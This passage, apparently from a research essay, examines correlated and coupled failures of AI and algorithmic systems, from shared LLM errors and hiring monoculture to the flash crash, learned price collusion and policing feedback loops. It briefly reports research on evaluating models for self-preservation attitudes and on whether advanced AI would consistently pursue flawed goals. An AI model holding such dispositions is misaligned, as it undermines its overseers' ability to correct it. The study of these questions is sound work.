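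Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because the same events surprise all forecasters. Two people who answer "50%" to every question have perfectly correlated errors, even if they work independently. But human forecasters also face the same surprises, and Spiro cites earlier work that puts their correlations at only 0.1 to 0.3.

### How alike today's models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. It used the answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models, the two models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of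 the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company, of similar size or with the same basic design tended to agree more. More accurate models also made mistakes that were more alike, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company, size and design. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

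This measure matters for second opinions because a user who gets different wrong answers from two models at least learns that something is wrong. Shared errors are also a problem when AI developers use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

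However, a comparison with random guessing may exaggerate how alike the models are. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and some questions are harder. Two students who have never met will often fall for the same trap in an exam. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed data from the same two leaderboards with a standard model from educational testing. It estimates the probability that model $j$ handles item $i$ correctly as

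$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how much ability matters for it, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. Each answer option counts as a separate item, so the formula can allow for tempting wrong answers. Any correlation left after subtracting these predictions counts as excess agreement.

When Jo and colleagues treated all items as equally easy, the models looked strongly correlated. When they let the items differ, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations even became slightly negative. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers, so this is partly a researcher revising his own result.)

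The new baseline also has a weakness, because it infers how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every model in the data shares a blind spot, the affected questions just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared almost uncorrelated. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models, some of which didn't share the blind spot. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any agreement. They conclude that the Hugging Face models form something of a monoculture, because the models fall into groups that match who built them better than what they are good at. The Helm data are inconclusive.

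How much this dispute matters depends on the decision. A hospital that needs a backup has to know how often both systems fail together, whether the cause is a shared blind spot or a hard case. The cause matters when a hospital is deciding whether to pay for a second supplier, because a model with different training may avoid the first model's blind spots but will probably also do badly on hard cases.

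Correlated errors in models lead to correlated errors in human decisions only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' later forecasts, but both were moving toward the truth. After accounting for this, Spiro found no significant influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence that there was none. Metaculus forecasters also had less reason than most people to follow a chatbot, since their combined forecasts were considerably more accurate than those of any of the three models.

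Spiro also compared the topics on which people and models were too quick to expect a "yes". The two patterns were already similar before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87 across only five topics. A likely explanation is that the models learned common human biases from human writing. If so, replacing a varied group of people with one model would mainly spread existing human errors to everyone rather than introduce new ones.

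### How a more accurate algorithm can leave everyone worse off

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even when nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm. The human evaluators err independently, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

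A small example shows what can happen. Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to any firm. The evaluators are noisy, and each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order makes that ranking half as likely. For the algorithm, each such pair multiplies the likelihood by 0.46. An evaluator then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is:

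| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets 6.18, less than the 6.21 each would get if both kept their evaluators.

When both firms use the algorithm, the loss comes from the second hire, because the second firm takes the second candidate from the same ranking instead of evaluating the remaining candidates again. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that has hired its first choice and needs another person. The committee can take the runner-up from its list, or meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates from scratch. Under the conditions of their theorem, meeting again is better on average. They proved that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a somewhat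 more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though it leaves them jointly worse off, while a much more accurate algorithm would still be an improvement.

In this example the loss is only about half a percent. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, with any number of firms and sources of advice, firms that choose their advice freely make hires worth at least half of the best possible total. If at least half the value of the hires in the best arrangement comes from people whom other firms have already hired, the current total is at least half the optimum. Otherwise, firms could get more than half the optimum by switching to the advice they would use in the best arrangement. Since none of them wants to switch, they must already be doing at least that well.

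The guarantee assumes that, for any two candidates, each source of advice is more likely to put them in the right order than in the wrong one. If sources can violate this assumption without limit, the loss is unbounded. A misgeneralized heuristic can easily violate it by relying on the wrong feature. For instance, the risk score that predicted medical costs probably ranked many Black patients below white patients who were slightly healthier.

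### Who gets shut out

A shared algorithm may also reject the same people everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated this with real résumés and job descriptions. Up to 20 employers hiring for the same kind of job each interviewed the quarter of applicants ranked highest by a randomly chosen language model. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That figure would have been about 0.3% if the employers had picked applicants independently at random, and 75% if they had all used the same model. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

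Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that this kind of exclusion is a poor objection to monoculture. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) An interview is worth little unless it leads to a job, and the number of jobs does not depend on how employers rank applicants. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without work under any system. If each employer has a different favorite, a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can be one of the ten. A shared algorithm might also make discrimination easier to find, because every decision can be traced to a single ranking.

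Kim and colleagues' second simulation, with 60 applicants for 30 jobs, supports part of this. Applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them. Of the model-based options, firms did worst when they all used a single randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each company, even though these models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

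Hedden and Raghavan take two other objections more seriously. One is that many independent judgments contain more information than a single one. They propose combining several algorithms into an ensemble and having every firm use its average score. In their simulations, this did slightly better than giving each firm its own algorithm, and both did better than one ordinary shared algorithm. But an ensemble requires building all the separate algorithms first, which they admit may be impractical. An ensemble also can't remove an error that all its algorithms share.

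The other objection is that people in a monoculture may stop learning. Suppose people repeatedly choose whichever of two treatments has the better record so far. If the better treatment has an unlucky start, people who share a single record will abandon it and never discover their mistake. Several groups with separate records are unlikely to all have the same bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, given enough time, a monoculture is more likely to misidentify the better option. Platforms can reduce this risk by occasionally testing options that look worse, and many already do.

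Their defense of monoculture against the charge of exclusion works for jobs, loans and college places, because rejecting one person leaves a place for another. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. The defense doesn't extend to a chatbot's errors, because if a model gives a million people the same wrong advice about a drug, nobody else gets better advice as a result.

### Random errors and consistent ones

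The harm from shared errors also depends on whether a model repeats the same mistake when given the same problem again. In their "Hot Mess" paper, Hägele and colleagues measured this by splitting error into bias and variance, using at least 30 answers to each question. They define "error incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0 for perfectly consistent errors to 1 for purely random ones.

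The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about risky attitudes such as a desire for self-preservation. Longer reasoning might have gone with more random errors only because harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but much less consistent.

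Model size had no such clear effect. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions, but the trend was weakly reversed on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

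Critics objected most strongly to the paper's conclusions about dangerous AI. Error incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a model fails or how much damage it does. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as highly coherent, and a skilled poker player who deliberately varies their play could count as incoherent. Critics also thought the original abstract overstated the link between model size and randomness. Another objection was that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one, so the comparison of short and long attempts may partly reflect the questions.

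These are good objections to using the paper to forecast how a superintelligent system would behave, but they weaken its measurements less. In an updated summary, Hägele and colleagues say the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence is inconsistent, and present their results as "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents. They also warn that consistent pursuit of badly chosen training goals remains a problem. Because their tasks had clear right answers, the researchers could not measure how much bias a flawed training signal would add.

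When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong 30% of the time at random, the majority of 21 independent answers will be wrong only about 3% of the time. If the model gets the question wrong every time, asking again doesn't help. Averaging is also rarely possible for an agent that acts in the world, because it can't undo an action such as a payment and try again.

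Similar arithmetic applies to the total harm from a deployed system, although Hägele and colleagues do not extend this result that far. If a billing system made random errors of about €10, as often too high as too low, the net error over a million bills would typically be about €10,000. A consistent overcharge of €1 per bill would add up to €1 million, a hundred times as much.

Random errors cancel in this way only when some can be too high and others too low, and even then only in the total. A customer who is overcharged €10 gains nothing from a stranger's discount. Injuries can't cancel at all, because one patient's escape from harm does not heal another. For harm of this kind, independence only keeps the total close to its average, which makes it easier to plan for.

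A consistent error also doesn't produce bad days unless many people run into it at around the same time. Suppose a chatbot always gives the wrong answer to one question about a drug. If 1,000 of its million daily users ask that question, there will be about 1,000 errors every day, as regular as independent ones. But if nobody asks until a news story prompts 11,000 people to ask on the same day, the same bias will produce 11,000 errors that day.

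An update can have the same effect as a news story, because it changes the answers for everyone at about the same time, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did. Releasing an update to a small share of users first limits how many people a new error can reach, if someone notices the error before the wider release.

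## Coupling: when systems react to one another

Coupled systems pass failures on because the output of one affects the input of another. Correlated systems fail in the same way because they share a flaw. For example, a main generator and its backup are correlated if they have the same faulty part, and coupled if the backup burns out because it suddenly has to take on the main one's load.

Correlation leaves the expected number of failures unchanged and only makes it more variable. Coupling can raise the expected number itself. If each failure causes $m$ further failures on average, one initial failure leads to a total of

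$$1+m+m^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-m}$$

as long as $m$ is below 1. The total is two failures if $m$ is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9 and twenty if it is 0.95. If $m$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the failures stop only when nothing is left to fail or someone intervenes.

Coupling takes three main forms. Many systems may depend on one bottleneck, several systems may react to one another's actions, or a system may learn from data that its own earlier output helped produce.

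### One queue for a whole fleet

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally a car also requests remote confirmation before it proceeds. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes taxis that froze and caused traffic jams.

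A queue can grow suddenly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and receive 15, nobody waits long. If the rate doubles to 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute, even though each car is as good at crossing intersections as before. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes half an hour to reach a person.

Stopped cars can then cause more stops. Soon after the outage, Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require answering one particular car first, which is difficult if the software treats every car as independent. Smith also speculated that poor handling of the queue could make delays compound, or that the cars had lost their wireless connection. Waymo's later account supports the first explanation. In it, Waymo doesn't say how many cars stopped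 or for how long, and attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage itself and the number of dark signals.

Engineers designed the confirmation rule, so it was not a learned heuristic that misgeneralized, but it failed in a similar way. Having cars ask for confirmation when they are unsure works well as long as few of them are unsure at the same time. Waymo says it introduced the rule out of caution during early deployment, that the rule worked in smaller outages, and that it is now refining the rule to match its current scale.

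Human review limits the harm from a powerful system, but it is often a bottleneck. A company that tests its review step on one action at a time won't learn what happens when thousands of actions need review at once. Waymo addresses this by telling its cars about regional power outages so that they cross intersections with dark traffic lights more decisively. That shortens the review queue, but it also means fewer human checks in unusual conditions.

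### The crash of May 6, 2010

The Waymo cars interfered with one another mostly by competing for the same staff and road. In a financial market, programs respond to one another directly, because each trade changes the prices and volumes that other programs use to decide what to do next.

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. US regulators traced this "flash crash" to one large sale. According to *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, WatersTechnology's summary of their report, a trader used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart*, a statement by a member of one of the regulatory commissions (Chilton, 2010), puts their value at over $4 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

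This rule uses volume as a proxy for how much the market can absorb. The proxy failed because high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were buying contracts and reselling them to each other. The official report called this a "hot potato" effect. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If the fast traders then pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800, even though no new buyer has appeared. The additional contracts give the fast traders more to pass around.

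FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the report's timeline. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the price of the futures fell by about 3%. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The crash was most intense between 2:45 and 2:46. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some 8,000 securities lost as much as 15% before rebounding.

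In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) examined records of the individual trades and concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. In the 2017 version, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the most active of these traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. So a pattern that had been unremarkable on the three previous days they studied contributed to a crash on the fourth.

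How much the loop contributed to the crash is uncertain. Chilton thought there was no single cause, because bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day and buyers were already scarce. Euromoney reported that some people in the industry were not convinced by the official explanation. People wrote these trading rules, so the crash is evidence of what can happen when simple rules of any origin are coupled, but not of how learned rules behave.

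### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied learned rules in a simulated market. Two sellers with similar products each let a program set their price in every period. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for every action in every situation. After each period, a program updates one entry:

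$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation (the two prices charged in the previous period) and $a$ is the program's new price. The profit it just earned is $\pi$, and $s'$ is the resulting situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how much a new result counts relative to old ones, and $\delta$ determines how much later profits count. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 table entries. The programs pick prices at random at first, then increasingly pick the price with the highest value in the table.

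Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through prices. Their profits reached 70% to 90%, depending on the settings, on a scale where 0% is the profit from ordinary competition and 100% is monopoly profit. The figure fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program typically cut its own price in response. For instance, if both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first program's long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The table can capture this without any planning, because the value of a price includes the value of the situation it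 leads to, and price cuts lead to price wars. When the researchers gave later profits much less weight, by lowering $\delta$ from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16%.

Once training ends, each program is just a table that gives a price for each pair of previous prices. It is a heuristic in the strict sense, but not a misgeneralized one. It does what its owner wanted, nearly as well as possible given how its rival behaves, but at the customers' expense.

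There are good reasons to doubt that this happens often in real markets. With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is eight years if a period lasts five minutes, although prices began to rise well before that. Sellers could train their programs in simulation first, but what the programs learn is mostly specific to one rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to a somewhat lower level than before in less than a tenth of the original time. When a competitor entered and left at random, the gain fell below 60%. All the programs were also of the same type, and companies rarely disclose what software they use.

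Pricing programs may even lower prices. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, summarizes their defenders' case. Some evidence suggests that landlords who use the programs adjust rents to the market more quickly, which can lower rents in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts give cartel members more incentive to undercut one another when they expect high demand.

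### A mistake that pays when everyone makes it

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) ran similar experiments with programs that trade securities. In their simulated market, two Q-learning programs receive an asset's true value and trade on that information. Aggressive trading moves the price toward the true value, which uses up the profit for both. The programs would earn more together if both traded cautiously, but each could then gain by trading more aggressively than the other.

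In nearly every kind of market that Dou and colleagues tried, the programs ended up trading cautiously, by one of two routes. One arose when little random trading disturbed prices. The programs then learned something like the pricing programs' strategy, in which both switched to bold trading for a while after a price movement suggested that someone had traded boldly.

In noisy markets this cannot work, because a price movement reveals too little about what the other program did. The programs still became cautious, because of a bias in how they learned. Suppose bold trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 8, but luck pushes the program's estimates above or below these averages. If a lucky streak raises the estimate for bold trading to 30, the program keeps trading boldly, gets ordinary results, and the estimate falls back toward 10. If an unlucky streak lowers the estimate to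 5, the program switches to cautious trading and stops collecting results on bold trading, so the estimate stays at 5. Only overestimates get corrected, and this affects bold trading most because its results depend more on luck.

More experimentation does not easily remove the bias. In the main experiments, each program tried every action more than a million times on average through random exploration alone. But each new result counted for 1% of the estimate, so about 95% of an estimate came from the last 300 tries. A run of bad results near the end of the exploration phase could still distort it.

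Dou and colleagues call the second route "artificial stupidity". Each program would earn more if it alone traded more boldly, so each is making a mistake. But because both make it, both earn more than they would under competition, at the expense of other traders, and prices carry less information about what assets are worth. A company normally has a reason to replace a program that learned the wrong lesson, but here the owner sees healthy profits and has little reason to look for an error. Among the cases in this section, this one comes closest to a shallow learned rule that does harm only because other systems have learned it too.

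In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, while the researchers themselves say the behavior involves no agreement, communication or intent. That is a reasonable complaint about the word, but the other traders lose money whatever the behavior is called. Calvano and colleagues reserve the term for high prices that depend on punishing price cuts, so they might not count the second route as collusion either.

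It is unknown whether this happens outside simulations. The simulated programs took between 20 million and 50 billion trading periods to settle, and Goldstein (2026) said in a talk at the European Central Bank's annual forum that the data for studying real markets are not readily available. Goldstein also described newer simulations where programs with some ability to plan pushed prices up together and then sold together, producing bubbles and sudden reversals. If that result holds up, planning adds a more violent failure to those that simple rules already produce, as the rival view would predict. But Dou and colleagues warn that regulators who limit the complexity or memory of trading programs may prevent the first route to collusion while making the learning bias worse.

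### Patrols that find crime where they look

A system can also be coupled to itself. Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to suggest where to send patrols. Patrols record the crimes they find, and those records go into the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this loop mathematically. In one example, a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. The goal is for patrols to match each area's share of crime, so B should get 52.4% of them.

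To see what the loop does instead, suppose a city has 1,000 patrols a month. It splits them evenly at first, then in proportion to the crimes that patrols found the month before.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 12 | 260 | 740 | 26 | 81 |
| 24 | 100 | 900 | 10 | 99 |
| 48 | 11 | 989 | 1 | 109 |

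In month 2, patrols are split exactly in proportion to crime. But B now has slightly more crime and patrols, so its share of the records is larger than its share of crime, and the gap widens every month. After four years, judging by the records, B has nearly 100 times as much crime as A.

The speed depends on how long the system keeps its records. If it keeps all of them and starts with 50 for each area, it needs about 150,000 records before B has twice as many as A. Ensign and colleagues proved that even when the system keeps all its records, all patrols go to the area with more crime in the long run. If the two areas have equal crime rates, patrols don't reliably settle into an even split, because the long-run split depends on the starting records and on chance.

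Ensign and colleagues ran a more realistic test using Oakland, California, data from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The two areas with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 incidents. Based on estimates of drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them.

Residents also report crimes, and these reports do not depend on where patrols go. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the error shrank. Their formula gives the first area a long-run share of about 60%, slightly above the correct 56.7%. This assumes that residents in both areas report crime at the true rate, but Ensign and colleagues point out that actual reporting is uneven.

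They also found a simple repair. If patrols go to an area 90% of the time, the system should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there. This cancels the effect of looking more often without changing the prediction software. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial product, the unrepaired system's allocations varied wildly from run to run, while the repaired system's fluctuated around the correct value. The repair works only if patrols find crimes at the true rate when they are present. All of these results come from simulations, so they don't show how far any real city's patrols drifted.

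In month 1, patrols were equal and the records reflected the true crime rates. The system's own decisions then made this training signal wrong, so asking whether the signal was right does not settle the case. A feed that learns from clicks on posts it selected has a similar loop.

### When the market corrects the pile-up

Coupling can also reduce a problem. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market where 50 shippers, each run by a language model, chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. Each shipper ranked three companies, and the load went to its highest-ranked company with room. Companies that turned customers away raised their prices.

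On the first day the shippers could not yet have influenced one another, so any agreement among them came from correlation alone. The correlation was strong, with the favorite company getting between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. For a given set of companies, the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favorite.

Then the shippers' choices began to affect one another. The favorite filled up, its price rose, and shippers tried other companies, including some that had no customer ratings yet. In one run, the favorite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Across runs, the top three companies' share fell from 79% to 42%, compared with 18% if shippers had chosen at random. When the researchers made prices respond more slowly, the favorite lost its lead later but just as completely. They infer that capacity limits caused shippers to spread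 out and that prices determined how quickly this happened. As shippers spread out, average prices rose from 0.53 to 0.96 and the shippers' gains from trade halved.

Preventing the pile-up worked better. When the platform displayed how much room each company had left, the top three companies' share ended at 29% instead of 46%, and the shippers' gains more than doubled. Mixing the three providers' models lowered the share only to 41%, and with five runs that drop could have been due to chance.

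Ezaki and colleagues conclude that the persistence of the concentration is "a property of the institutions, not of the model population". Their own results suggest this is too strong, because the kind of system reacting to the market's rules also mattered a great deal. With all 20 companies on display, the share ended at 43% for OpenAI's model and 51% for Google's, but for Anthropic's it stayed between 25% and 31% however many companies the shippers could see. When the researchers replaced the language models with one rigid formula that all shippers followed, the shippers found trucks for only 23% of loads, compared with about 90% for the language models. Capacity limits and prices can spread demand only if the shippers respond to them.

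### Whether the whole optimizes something that no part does

A group of coupled systems can strongly optimize a score that no member optimizes on its own. Calvano and colleagues trained each pricing program only on its own seller's profit, but together the programs got most of the way to the highest possible joint profit. In 92% of the simulations, the pair returned to its usual prices from every possible starting point.

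Still, the pair does not maximize joint profit well. When one seller had much lower costs than the other, maximizing joint profit required shifting sales to the lower-cost seller. The programs instead divided the gains in favor of the less efficient seller, and the profit gain fell from 85% to 71%. In Grace's terms, the pair is a weak pseudo-agent, meaning that it makes high joint profits much more likely but does not take every opportunity to raise them. The biased traders are a weaker one, because although they also earn high joint profits, nothing protects those profits. An owner who installed a better program could probably take a larger share without being punished.

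The policing loop also drifts toward an optimum, the split of patrols that produces the most recorded crime, although its only task was to predict. In the calculation above, patrols find 105 crimes in the first month and 110 in month 48, which is practically the most that 1,000 patrols can find. By then, area A has almost no patrols. The arithmetic is the same as in the proof by Barzdukas and colleagues, where training gradually eliminates every policy that earns less reward than the best one.

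Some coupled failures, such as the flash crash and the stranded taxis, are better described as breakdowns, because it is hard to name a score that they pushed upward. When coupled systems do push a score upward, inspecting them separately will not reveal it, since an inspector would find only a table of prices or a count of incidents. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could obtain companies' pricing programs and test them in a replica of the market. Because programs learn to coordinate with particular rivals, the authorities would need to test each program with the rivals it actually faces.

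## How an engagement-ranking feed works and what kind of failure it is

What people click on determines what a social media feed shows them, and what it shows them affects what they click on next. Feeds reach billions of people, and critics blame them for serious harm, although the ranking software does little or no planning. This makes feeds a standard example of how a shallow proxy could be dangerous at scale. How well the example fits depends on how the ranking works.

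### From millions of posts to one screen

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes four stages in an engagement-ranking feed. Moderation first removes or flags posts that break the platform's rules. Candidate selection then cuts what may be millions of remaining posts to about 500 that might interest a particular user. In the ranking stage, the software scores each candidate by how engaging it is likely to be and sorts the posts by score. The last stage adjusts the order, for instance to keep one person's posts from filling the screen.

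The scores come from a trained model that predicts what the user would do with each post, such as like it, reply to it or keep watching. According to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), most major platforms base these predictions on how similar users responded to similar posts. One person's clicks therefore change other people's feeds. Of the 100 users surveyed in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 had deliberately engaged with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence what others see.

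The predictions are not very accurate for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them. But the software only needs an order, and small differences in probability are enough to produce one. Suppose a platform uses these invented weights:

$$\text{score}=1\cdot P(\text{like})+10\cdot P(\text{reply})+0.002\cdot(\text{expected seconds of viewing})$$

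Two posts compete for the top of the screen. One is a friend's holiday photo, and the other says that parents who give their children phones are lazy. For every 1,000 times the platform shows each post, the model predicts:

| Post | Likes | Replies | Seconds of viewing | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 40 | 4 | 6,000 | 40 + 40 + 12 = 92 |
| Lazy parents | 10 | 12 | 12,000 | 10 + 120 + 24 = 154 |

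The provocative post ranks higher, although it gets a quarter as many likes as the photo. If a reply counted the same as a like, the photo would rank higher, with 56 points to 46. The order flips when a reply is worth 2.25 likes. The formula has no term for the content of a reply, so an insult counts as much as a congratulation.

Real platforms also subtract points from posts that are probably clickbait, low-quality news or the work of fake accounts. If the second post lost 100 points this way, the photo would rank above it again. But these penalties depend on a classifier recognizing that a post belongs to one of the categories, and a sincere insult to parents is neither clickbait nor fake.

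### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced a major change to its ranking. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, described the aim as making the feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". The company introduced a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Narayanan pieced together how it worked from public statements and leaked documents. In simplified form,

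$$\text{MSI}=a\sum_i w_i\,P_i$$

where $P_i$ is the predicted chance of one type of interaction, such as a comment, and $w_i$ is a weight that employees set by hand. The factor $a$ is higher for posts from people close to the user. Narayanan reads it as a deliberate attempt to favor friends and family even where this reduced engagement in the short term.

Other evidence suggests that Facebook chose the metric in good faith. Fortune's *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (2018) reported that the changes cut the time people spent on the site by roughly 5%, and that Mark Zuckerberg expected people to interact more with each other over time. But according to a 2019 internal research note reported by KVIA, an American local news outlet, MSI had quickly helped with Facebook's "engagement problem". A company can sincerely want friends to talk to each other and also need more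 activity on its site, and it can easily believe in a metric that seems to provide both.

Facebook's ranking counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like, so a 1% chance of a reshare counted as much as a 30% chance of a like. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported a complaint from Jonah Peretti of the media company BuzzFeed that a BuzzFeed list of things white people supposedly say had spread widely while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. The list had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's business depended on going viral, so Peretti was not a neutral observer, but in 2019 Facebook itself realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material.

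In 2020, Facebook cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 but kept the weight of a comment high. Narayanan suspects this fix backfired too, because divisive posts reliably get comments. A former social media producer at Fox News said the channel had posted divisive content intentionally.

### How rewarding engagement can lift extreme posts

A post can also rank higher because of who reacts to it. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied how the most politically committed users can determine what others see. They first showed 432 Americans lists of ten news articles about the same event, from outlets ranging from far left to far right. Each participant chose one article to open, then said whether they would like or share it.

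People preferred articles that matched their own politics, and moving up one place in the ranking made an article about 9% more likely to get the click. After opening an article, about half of the participants with the most extreme views said they would like or share it, compared with 30% to 40% of the others.

These differences matter once likes and shares affect the ranking. In the study's model, a click adds one point to an article's popularity, and a like or share can add another 100. Someone who likes or shares half of what they open adds 51 points per click on average, and someone who does so 35% of the time adds 36, so the first person has about 40% more influence on the ranking. Articles that such people prefer move up, get more clicks because of their position, and gain more points from those clicks.

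In a second experiment with 1,534 participants, the order of articles changed as people clicked. Some participants shared one list ranked only by clicks. The others saw a list ranked with heavy weight on likes and shares, which for left- and right-leaning users counted only the behavior of their own political group. Under the second system, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side. For right-leaning users, far-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2, and centrist ones fell from 2.4 to 5.5.

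Participants in the political center, however, showed no significant change in what they clicked on. The experiment introduced personalization and the engagement reward together, so it can't show how much each contributed. In simulations that varied them separately, both made consumption more extreme and polarized, but personalization had the stronger effect. D'Ignazi and colleagues interpret Facebook's 2018 change as increasing both personalization and the reward for engagement. Their experiments measured what people chose to read over a short time on an artificial site, and did not test whether anyone's opinions changed.

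### Misspecification or misgeneralization

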